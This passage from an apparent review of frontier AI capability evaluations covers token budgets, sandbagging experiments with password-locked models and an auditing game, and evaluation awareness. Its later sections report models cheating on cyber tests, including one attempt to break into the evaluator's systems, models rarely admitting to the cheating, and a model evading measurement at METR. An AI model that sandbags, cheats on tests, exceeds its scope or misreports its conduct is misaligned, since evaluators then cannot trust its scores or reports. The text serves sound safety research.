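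The 2026 paper tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving as the budget grew, but at large budgets, continuing an attempt brought smaller gains than starting new, independent attempts would have. An evaluator looking for the worst case therefore has to try both long attempts and repeated ones.

On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat when it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. On the second cyber test, The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, two of five models levelled off within 100 million tokens. A curve can flatten because the model is weak or because it has nearly finished the test. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, got stuck early, while Mythos Preview, the newest,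 had completed most of the steps.

### Longer tasks need larger budgets

Evaluators often summarise a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would take. AISI estimates that increasing the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million raises the best models' 80% time horizon on its cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14.

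The computing budget also affects how fast models appear to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models get more out of the extra computing. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improve mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, while their savings in tokens are less consistent. A budget that was large enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

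AISI made these curves from long attempts by counting how many succeeded within each smaller budget. METR notes that this differs slightly from running separate tests at each budget, because a model that knows it has little time may choose a different approach.

AISI also compared the tokens a task requires with the time it takes a person. It used 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and took the cheapest successful run for each. The relationship was roughly a power law:

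tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with *b* between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. Token use rises much faster under this rule than in AISI's own fitted relationship. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so even with an exponent of 1.0, a week-long task should take 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the rule of thumb implies a million times as many. The fitted exponent is the better guide within the range AISI tested, but neither is much use for estimating token use on week-long tasks.

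The time a human needs for an individual task is a poor predictor of how many tokens an agent will use on it. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), which covers 500 software problems, the rank correlation between experts' difficulty ratings and the tokens agents used was only 0.32. About 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour. These figures include all the tokens agents used, even wasted ones, while AISI looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest, so both results can be right.

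### Where more computing doesn't help

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, though more computing might still help. Nearly every run ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and almost none used up the 10 million tokens available. Ten separate attempts also raised the share of questions solved from 50% to 78%. But that score counts the best of the ten answers, as chosen by a grader with a physician's marking scheme, and a person using the model for advice would have no such grader.

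Repeated attempts make a model more likely to produce the right answer at least once, but majority voting may still select a wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts will include the right answer 97% of the time, but with enough votes the wrong answer wins almost every time. This may explain why Wallace and colleagues found that voting among many copies of gpt-oss didn't raise its score on a multiple-choice biology test. In research by Brown and colleagues (2024), quoted by METR, the share of problems solved by at least one sample kept growing as the number of samples increased across four orders of magnitude. When answers couldn't be checked automatically, majority voting levelled off after several hundred samples. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar gap in ten leading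 models, which often produced a right answer and then failed to choose it.

Longer attempts can lower the score. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two mid-sized open-weight models did best on competition mathematics with about 12,000 tokens and got worse with more. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) includes a task in which agents estimate redshift, a measurement used in astronomy. Agents without background information did worse when given more time, apparently because they went further with a wrong approach, while agents that knew how the task's interface worked did better.

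AISI attributes the pattern to feedback. More computing seems to help most where an agent can check its own work. Running an exploit shows whether it works, which helps an attacker choose among finished attempts and lets the agent correct itself during a long one. Laboratory protocols rarely allow such a quick check.

The experiment by McFadyen and colleagues partly supports this. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers added 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 points when they didn't. Feedback also helped a little on SWE-Bench Pro but made no significant difference on TerminalBench or FrontierMath, perhaps because models could already run code there to test their ideas. On HealthBench, the models saw their scores and still didn't do significantly better, so a lack of feedback can't be the only thing limiting them. McFadyen and colleagues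 suggest that the models may lack the medical knowledge, that the AI grader may limit the scores, or that the scaffold may not suit the task.

The evidence that small budgets understate dangerous capabilities is strong for hacking but limited for biology. Medical conversations and multiple-choice questions are very different from an agent working on a biological problem for days with specialist software. Some of that software would give quick feedback, and a larger budget might help there as much as it does in hacking.

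### Setting a budget

AISI is trying to define *minimum informative budgets* by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing with more computing. Below such a budget, a model might score low only because it ran out of tokens. On the capture-the-flag tasks, performance hadn't leveled off at 50 million tokens for any of the ten models, and AISI says the latest models score higher with 100 million or more.

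Individual runs are affordable. In the March study, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest challenges approached $100 per run. Repetition makes testing expensive. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model under one set-up, and a thorough search compares many set-ups. The longest tasks cost even more. AISI mentions a recent model that used up to a billion tokens rebuilding existing software from scratch.

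Too small a token budget can make an agent fail more often and use more energy per solved task. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent with a budget of 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 runs on one type of task, because it used up its tokens before writing anything. With double the budget, it passed 32 of 62, and the energy used per solved task fell by a factor of at least eight.

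Irregular proposes choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high with a tiny budget because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that would fail anyway. The budget at the lowest point is the most economical, but it isn't necessarily the right one for a worst-case test. An attacker who needs only one success against a valuable target may be willing to pay for inefficient attempts, and the tasks that a model solves only late in a run may decide its tier.

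Evaluators could use much less compute if they could predict the results of large runs from small ones. Even a run that reaches its token budget without succeeding shows that success would have taken more tokens, if it came at all. Jorgensen and colleagues used such data to distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation involved five runs on each of 107 tasks, at 50 million tokens apiece. For repeated attempts, *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) used results on easier questions to forecast how pass@k would grow on harder ones.

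Telling two model generations apart is easier than predicting how the newer one will perform at 50 million tokens. Extrapolating performance in a straight line is risky because the curves may bend. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance eventually levelled off in every release period it examined, but that the largest useful budget grew over time, so an older model's curve is an unreliable guide to where a newer one's will flatten. Jorgensen and colleagues also found that the tasks a new model solves for the first time are hard to predict. They conclude that evaluators will have to keep doing longer runs, with forecasts as a supplement.

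## What if the model holds back or breaks the rules of the test?

Even with a very large token budget, a test gives a misleading score if the model doesn't do the task as the evaluators set it. The model may refuse, and the scorer may count the refusal as a failure. It may sandbag, deliberately doing worse than it can. Or it may get the answer through a shortcut that the rules forbid, which evaluators call *cheating*.

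Refusals and sandbagging make the tier too low. The helpful-only version of the invented hacking model solved 35 exercises, five short of the threshold. If it could have solved six more but refused them or failed them on purpose, it belongs in the higher tier. Cheating usually makes the tier too high. Suppose the model had scored 42 but found six of the answers in a file the evaluators left on the practice machines. Its hacking ability would be nearer 36, so it would belong in the lower tier.

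Refusals are the easiest of these problems to fix, since they usually show up in the transcript and a helpful-only version of the model removes most of them. But the fix can introduce a less visible problem. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that training against explicit refusals could accidentally produce a model that answers every request but does worse than it could on some. The same could happen when a developer tries to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge but only suppresses it.

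### Models built to hide an ability

A low score can mean either that a model lacks an ability or that it isn't showing it, so evaluators can't use ordinary models to check that their elicitation works. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by building models with a measurable hidden ability.

Researchers trained each model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt included a password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The finished model's score with the password shows what it can do, and the researchers then tried to reach that score without the password. They did this for writing code, explaining faults in code, competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Their models had about seven billion parameters, which is small compared with today's leading models.

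Fine-tuning on good worked examples was the most effective method. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its full ability, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, because Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The problem is likely to get worse as models improve, since evaluators may have no examples better than the model's own best work.

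Reinforcement learning needs only a grader, but it was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining faults, as long as the locked model's default answers were right often enough. In mathematics, the default answers imitated a very weak model and were so rarely right that training had little to reinforce. When the researchers trained a model to produce random text by default, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

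In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made hidden abilities harder to recover by using circuit breaking, a training technique that disrupts the internal activity behind particular outputs. According to Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning still recovered the hidden ability, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs, failed on the circuit-broken models.

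### An auditing game

The researchers in these experiments knew which models were hiding something, but real evaluators don't. Taylor and colleagues at AISI, FAR.AI (a research nonprofit) and Anthropic therefore set up a game between two teams. A red team prepared five models, two of which held back on some tests unless given a password. A blue team had to work out which models were holding back, and on which tests. It had 160 person-hours without training the models, then another 80 in which it could train them. It also had a small model that it knew to be honest, for comparison.

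The red team tried to make the honest models look suspicious. It gave two of them harmless but odd habits and padded a third, small model to make it look much larger. The table shows the blue team's estimate of how likely it was that each model was holding back.

| Model | What it was | Suspicion before training | Suspicion after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on many tests | 25% | 96% |
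| Oak | Held back only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

To be counted as correct, the blue team had to give at least a 90% probability that a model was holding back if it was, and at most 50% if it was honest. By that standard, the team got one model right in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence to meet these cut-offs, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

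The most worrying result involved Cedar. The red team had trained it to imitate a real, smaller model, so its mistakes looked genuine. After the first phase, the blue team recommended deploying only Cedar out of the five models.

The blue team had relied heavily on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It expected the right prompt to raise the score of a model that was holding back, but many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, helped the honest models just as much. Yew looked suspicious because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. That was normal for a model of its real size, but Yew seemed much larger, so the team expected better. The team also measured signs of deception in the models' internal activity. These measurements correctly flagged Cedar, but they also flagged Baobab because of its double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to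 act on them.

Training worked much better. For each test it had time for, the blue team fine-tuned the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task. Cedar then scored higher than it had even with the password. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking puzzles, but a later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points.

Other kinds of training were less useful. Training the models to comply with harmful requests raised no scores and lowered many, although it had worked in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies often used training material much closer to the tests. Training a model on one test and scoring it on another worked well for Cedar but did almost nothing for Oak.

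The Oak result is compatible with the 2024 study, where fine-tuning in one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. In those experiments, the model was also holding back in the subject that the examples came from. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead used examples from a subject they hadn't locked, fine-tuning was not very effective. Oak held back only on hacking, so the examples of ordinary coding also came from a subject where it wasn't holding back. Evaluators would often prefer to train on harmless tasks, but if a model holds back only in the hazardous subject, they may need good examples from that subject, and those can be scarce or too dangerous to write.

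### False alarms

The blue team couldn't treat every gain from training as proof of sandbagging. Fine-tuning on one example raised Baobab's score on a set of science questions by ten points, but it also raised the trusted comparison model's score on a reasoning test by ten points. Oak gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its password, so training did more than remove the password lock.

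Most of these false alarms don't matter for assigning a tier, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model can get the same ten points whether or not it was holding back. They matter more when someone has to decide whether a developer has been dishonest or a model is deceiving its testers.

Some gains aren't real improvements, though. After training, most of the models played tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. Their opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win by replaying the moves in its one example. Evaluators can catch this by scoring the model on new tasks, as they should after any fine-tuning.

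Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. They recommend that developers train the model on examples of the tested task where they can, which also corrects for ordinary poor elicitation. But they warn that training a reasoning model to copy another model's worked examples could disrupt its reasoning, and that nobody may be able to write a perfect example for open-ended research.

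### Would a real model hide its ability in the same way?

A model that began holding back by itself might be harder to unlock than these were. A password lock is a simple rule, and in most of these experiments the researchers added it to a model that was already trained. Greenblatt and colleagues tested how much the timing mattered, using very small models and a toy task. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the number was still small.

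A real sandbagging model might also respond to the elicitation itself. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it might perform well whenever it appeared to be in training and continue to underperform elsewhere. It might also fail so consistently that reinforcement learning had no successes to reward. The 2024 experiments with mathematics and random text had the same problem, although the cause there was a weak starting point and not deliberate underperformance.

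On the other hand, a real model might be easier to catch. The red team trained Cedar directly to underperform, so Cedar didn't have to reason about when or how to do it. A model without that training would probably have to work this out during the test, and might reveal this in its written reasoning or make clumsy mistakes. In a practice round of the game, a model that had learned to underperform from written instructions sometimes made obviously deliberate errors. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't sandbag undetected unless someone trained them to, but say they can't give strong assurances.

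The locked models therefore tell us more about how a dishonest developer could fool outside testers than about what a model might do unprompted. Even on the first question the evidence is limited, because the auditing game had one blue team and ten models, including those in the practice round, and both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same original model.

Training can also make a model give wrong answers when it knows the right ones, even if nobody has locked its abilities and it isn't holding back strategically. While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic saw it repeatedly work out that the area of a triangle was 24 and then answer 48. The answer key was wrong, so training had rewarded the model for saying 48. Anyone who marked that answer as wrong would have underestimated the model's mathematical ability. Anthropic saw this behaviour in a number of cases during training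 but doesn't expect it to happen often elsewhere.

### What developers check and admit

Anthropic ran its automated tests for biological and other weapons risks on several versions of Opus 4.6 from different points in training, including helpful-only ones. The system card, its published account of the model's testing, gives the highest score from any version. This guards against sandbagging, or deliberately holding back, by one version. It wouldn't help if they all held back in the same way, which is possible because they share most of their training.

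Anthropic also randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness and any sign that the tested model had considered such behaviour. A researcher then reviewed the grader's responses for every transcript it had marked as possible sandbagging, along with others it had scored as concerning. If 1% of transcripts contained something the grader could recognise, a sample of that size would almost certainly include some. But Cedar's transcripts contained nothing the blue team could recognise. Anthropic called its check lightweight. It is best suited to finding leftover refusals and openly stated reluctance.

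A model has to recognise tests to hold back only on them. This is called *evaluation awareness*. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that research by OpenAI, Anthropic and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has shown that leading models can very reliably distinguish tests from real use. Some models also reason about how to respond strategically.

Evaluation awareness is a danger because a model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform on it. The awareness doesn't lower a score by itself, since the model can still do its best, and most hacking puzzles are obviously tests anyway.

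Anthropic treats this as an open problem. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that current ways of measuring this are imperfect. According to the risk report, a model could lower its performance on dangerous-capability tests because a person told it to or because it chose to, for example to improve its chances of release. Anthropic is describing a possibility here, not reporting that it caught a model doing this on a test that decided a tier.

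The company responds by making its tests more realistic, partly by basing them on real internal transcripts, and by keeping other evidence that doesn't depend on realism. Realism probably helps most with tests of how a model tends to behave. It is hard to make a set of 100 hacking exercises look like anything other than a test, so fine-tuning on good examples seems to be the better protection for capability tests.

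### Shortcuts that inflate a score

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and analyses its cyber tests in detail. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against the rules, and the model uses it to reach the goal in a way the task shouldn't allow. The model doesn't have to intend to deceive.

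Every model in the analysis attempted to cheat on some of the cyber tests without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* says there were five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI thinks the rate depends largely on how a developer trained the model.

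Models often searched the internet for solutions, attacked a computer that wasn't the target, or probed the test software for a leaked answer. On one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

AISI's figures count attempts to cheat, and it says that it may have missed some. An attempt inflates the score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. AISI staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability results they publish, and as far as they know, no undetected cheating has affected those results. CAISI searched its own past transcripts and found several cases in which models had successfully cheated on coding and cyber tests. Evaluators can't rely on asking the model afterwards, because in AISI's experiments, models didn't reliably admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half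 the time.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Once evaluators have found the cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

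| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | How often the model succeeds within the rules |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | How often it succeeds when it doesn't cheat |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | How often it gets a passing result by any means |

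Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats five times. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluators count the cheating attempts as failures, 60% if they leave them out, and 80% if they count them as successes. Without the opportunity to cheat, the model might have solved the task in anywhere from none to all five of those attempts, so its honest success rate on these ten attempts could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

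The middle figure assumes that the cheating attempts would otherwise have succeeded about as often as the honest ones. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, 60% is too high. Leaving attempts out also discards data. METR had none left for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval around 71 hours is so wide.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the resulting 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The rule makes sense for a customer who wants to know how much legitimate work the model will finish, and it stops a model from getting credit for exploiting flaws in the test. But a score that counts cheating or refusal as failure isn't a safe basis for placing a model in a low tier, because the model might have been able to do the task properly.

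Counting cheating as success can instead overstate a model's ability, since a real target won't contain the test's hidden answer. The figure of over 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, is also an extrapolation, because METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer. Counting cheating as success still gives a useful upper limit. If a model stays below a threshold even when every successful cheat counts in its favour, the cheating can't have hidden enough ability in those attempts to change its tier. If the two ways of counting put the model on different sides of the threshold, the evaluators need to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

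In hacking tests, evaluators also need to look at what the shortcut involved. Finding a published solution online shows little about how a model would do against a new target. But if the model breaks into the computer running the test, it has shown the kind of skill that a cyber tier is supposed to measure, so it makes sense to fail the attempt on the exercise and still count the break-in as evidence of dangerous ability.

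METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That judgement may well be correct, but it is based very little on the test METR set out to run. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's account, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

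## Can testing show that a dangerous capability is absent?

METR's judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold is a *rule-out*, a finding that a model lacks the ability a threshold describes. A rule-out is harder to support than a finding that the model has the ability. Breaking into a practice machine once without cheating shows that a model can do it, but 300 failures could mean either that it can't or that the evaluators missed the prompt, scaffold or training that would have worked.

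Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of MIRI conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that current methods can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have elicited a model's best performance. They give an example from hacking. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw in software, on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and 100% when it had several.

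They add that a failed search is not, on its own, strong evidence that an ability is missing. That seems right, but the strength of the evidence depends on how good the search was. Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 30% chance that a model has some ability. If their search would find the ability 90% of the time when it exists, a failed search lowers that chance to about 4%. If the search would find it only half the time, the chance falls to about 18%. So most of the argument about ruling out abilities is about how evaluators could know how likely their search was to find the ability if it existed.

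### The premises of a rule-out

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what a developer has to assume to get from failed tests to a claim of safety. Put as an argument, it runs like this:

1. The evaluators have identified every route by which the model could cause the harm.
2. A model that could follow one of those routes would also succeed at the proxy task for it.
3. If anyone relevant could get the model to succeed at the proxy tasks, the evaluators would have done so.
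4. The evaluators couldn't.
5. So the model can't cause the harm.

The logic is fine, and only the fourth premise comes from the test itself. The other three need separate support.

The second premise is stricter than it looks. Evaluators who want to show that a model is dangerous look for a *sufficient* proxy, a test that only something capable of the real thing could pass. But to show that a model is safe, they need a *necessary* proxy, a test that anything capable of the real thing could pass. The 100 hacking exercises may not be necessary in this sense. A criminal group could get into a hospital's network by tricking its staff, and a model that wrote convincing messages could help with that while failing every exercise.

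Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three premises for misuse, because evaluators only have to match attackers in knowing the routes and drawing out the model's abilities. They see no current way to justify the premises for a model acting on its own. Such a model might notice routes that people had missed, or take one that didn't require the skill that the proxy task tests.

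Developers also use test results that rule out a dangerous ability today to decide that they can safely keep training. This further assumes that the ability depends on some easier *precursor* ability, that the precursor will appear first, and that the gap between the two will be long enough for the next round of tests to fall inside it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can rigorously justify these assumptions at present. A single improvement in training might produce both abilities at once.

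They want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and defend them to outside experts, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate. The requirement to halt is by far the more demanding part, because by their own account many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well.

### What 300 failures prove

Even if the proxy is perfect, a run of failures leaves some room for success. As in the pass@k formula, a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt has a (1 − p)^n chance of failing *n* times in a row. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

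(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1%, because any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that result. But a 1% success rate would still produce about 10,000 successes in a million attempts, and an attacker who could make 100 attempts offline would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million failures without a success. At $10 a run, the average in AISI's March study, that would cost $30 million.

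Evaluators also tend to have fewer independent attempts than runs. If they run each of 60 tasks five times, and the result depends entirely on the task, the 300 runs provide only 60 independent observations and the bound is 5%.

The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt that the evaluators sampled, and it is an average over those prompts. Suppose that one jailbreak in 300 works every time and the rest never work. A random sample of 300 jailbreaks has a 37% chance of missing the one that works. An attacker who finds it, or reads about it on a forum, will keep using it and succeed every time, even though the average success rate is a third of one percent.

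Testing puts no bound on a model's success rate with methods that the evaluators never tried. Three hundred failures with GPT-4 Turbo's original scaffold would not have limited how often it could succeed with Naptime's. Evaluators also cannot try every method. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

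### When evaluators can stand in for attackers

For misuse, though, evaluators can rule out a dangerous capability without finding the model's true limit, as long as they do at least as well as the attacker would. Redwood Research makes this point by comparing 100 contractors with lone-wolf terrorists. The essay calls using a red team in place of the attacker *human-bounding elicitation*.

Besides a stronger red team, this kind of testing needs a *stationary* deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay as they were during the test. Real deployments change, so Redwood Research suggests treating them as a series of stationary periods and testing again in each. That works while the weights are secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can respond to a bad result. If the weights are public, the red team can still keep up with a lone attacker by reading the same new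 research, but nobody can recall the model if a later test finds a dangerous capability.

Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle but object that current evaluations don't meet its conditions. They think it extremely likely that today's evaluators overlook important threats or fail to draw out abilities. Evaluators have an advantage when they can fine-tune a helpful-only version of the model while attackers can use only a monitored chat service. That advantage disappears if somebody steals the weights, so ruling out a capability depends on the developer's security as well as its testing. State attackers are even harder to account for, because outsiders don't know what they can do. Barnett and Thiergart allow that a state might not bother with a model no better than its own specialists, unless the model made the work much cheaper.

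Even a red team more skilled than any attacker can fail to show what the model would do in use. To address this, Redwood Research describes a second substitution, *generalisation-bounding elicitation*, in which the developer prompts or trains a version of the model that performs at least as well in the test as the real one might after release. Sandbagging is the best-known obstacle, but Redwood is also concerned about more mundane ones.

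Training on human demonstrations may teach the model a worse method than its own. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants, so copying people might have held them back. A model might also gain the ability to learn over a month of work by generalising from shorter tasks, in which case its developers would have no training method that reliably brought that ability out. Redwood Research regards the effectiveness of elicitation as a messy empirical question. That seems right, so the fact that developers fine-tuned a model doesn't settle the third premise.

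### Inability arguments

Engineers in other industries make claims of this sort in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and stresses that engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. The simplest kind for an AI model is an *inability argument*, which is an argument that the model couldn't cause serious harm even without safeguards.

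*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Below it are *risk models*, the template's name for threat models. In one example, a technically competent person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Each risk model leads to proxy tasks, and each proxy task to tests under specified conditions.

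The claims at the bottom are specific enough to check, such as that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of flaw-finding tasks. The comparison is with an apprentice because the risk model concerns a non-expert who becomes as effective as an apprentice. If the non-expert and the model together can't match an apprentice, the model hasn't raised that person to that level.

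The template records the weak points next to the claims. Whenever the argument substitutes one claim for another, it needs a side-claim to justify the step. For example, inferring "is bad at finding flaws" from "fails these exercises" requires a side-claim that the exercises are representative. The template also lists reasons a claim might be false as *defeaters*. This doesn't make the premises true, but it lets critics see which one to challenge.

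Goemans and colleagues choose the easiest risk models, those that demand the least sophisticated abilities, instead of trying to test every attack. They reason that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with anything harder. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that the same tasks are easy for models and for people. That is doubtful, since a model may know obscure technical material and still mismanage its time on a simple puzzle, as gpt-oss did. Choosing the easiest risk models would be safer if the developer ranked tasks by how hard they are for models, at least as a check.

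The template also sets aside attacks of a completely new type, which evaluators can't list in advance. For these it relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and evidence that the developer would respond effectively. So part of the argument is no longer about what the model can't do. Goemans and colleagues say an open-weight release may need more foresight, because the developer can't take the model offline. They present the template as a proof of concept. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument around several dangerous abilities and likewise doesn't claim that its sketch would be sound or sufficient, even for near-term systems.

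### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

The 3/n bound counts all failed attempts equally, but some come closer to success than others. One harmful request might have a 2% chance of getting a dangerous answer and another a one-in-a-billion chance, but a single try at each will probably produce two refusals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to predict dangerous answers that do not appear in a small test.

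For each test query, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. They can often calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each next token, without waiting for the behaviour to occur. They then convert each probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare maximums, suggests that among the top scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a threshold should fall in roughly a straight line as the threshold rises. The team fits that line to the ten highest scores and extends it. With 1,000 test queries, they can observe how high a one-in-1,000 query scores, and they use the line to estimate the score of a one-in-100,000 query.

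The team, mostly from Anthropic, tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000, testing two Claude models and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

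Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but is only loosely related to useful help. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when some query would work more than half the time.

The method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. This may be roughly true of ordinary users if the developer samples from past traffic, but it won't be true of attackers who change their approach after each refusal. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt. They checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, while a popular model handles billions of queries. A line fitted to ten points can also change considerably from one sample to another.

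In these experiments, the models generally had the information but had learned to refuse to give it. The forecasts predict how often refusals will fail at scale, so they are useful for judging safeguards but can't rule out a capability.

### Changing the model to bound what prompts can do

Che and colleagues instead attack the model harder than a user could, much as structural engineers test buildings under heavier loads than they expect. They use *model tampering*, which means altering a model's weights or internal activity. If tampering brings out at least as much of a capability as any prompt does, its result is a cautious estimate of what prompts that nobody has invented yet could bring out.

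They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, "unlearn" hazardous biology. They saved each method's model at eight points in training and added one published model, for a total of 65 versions. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt-based attacks and six kinds of tampering, and tested the models on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25%. The table gives results for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight methods.

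| Model | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
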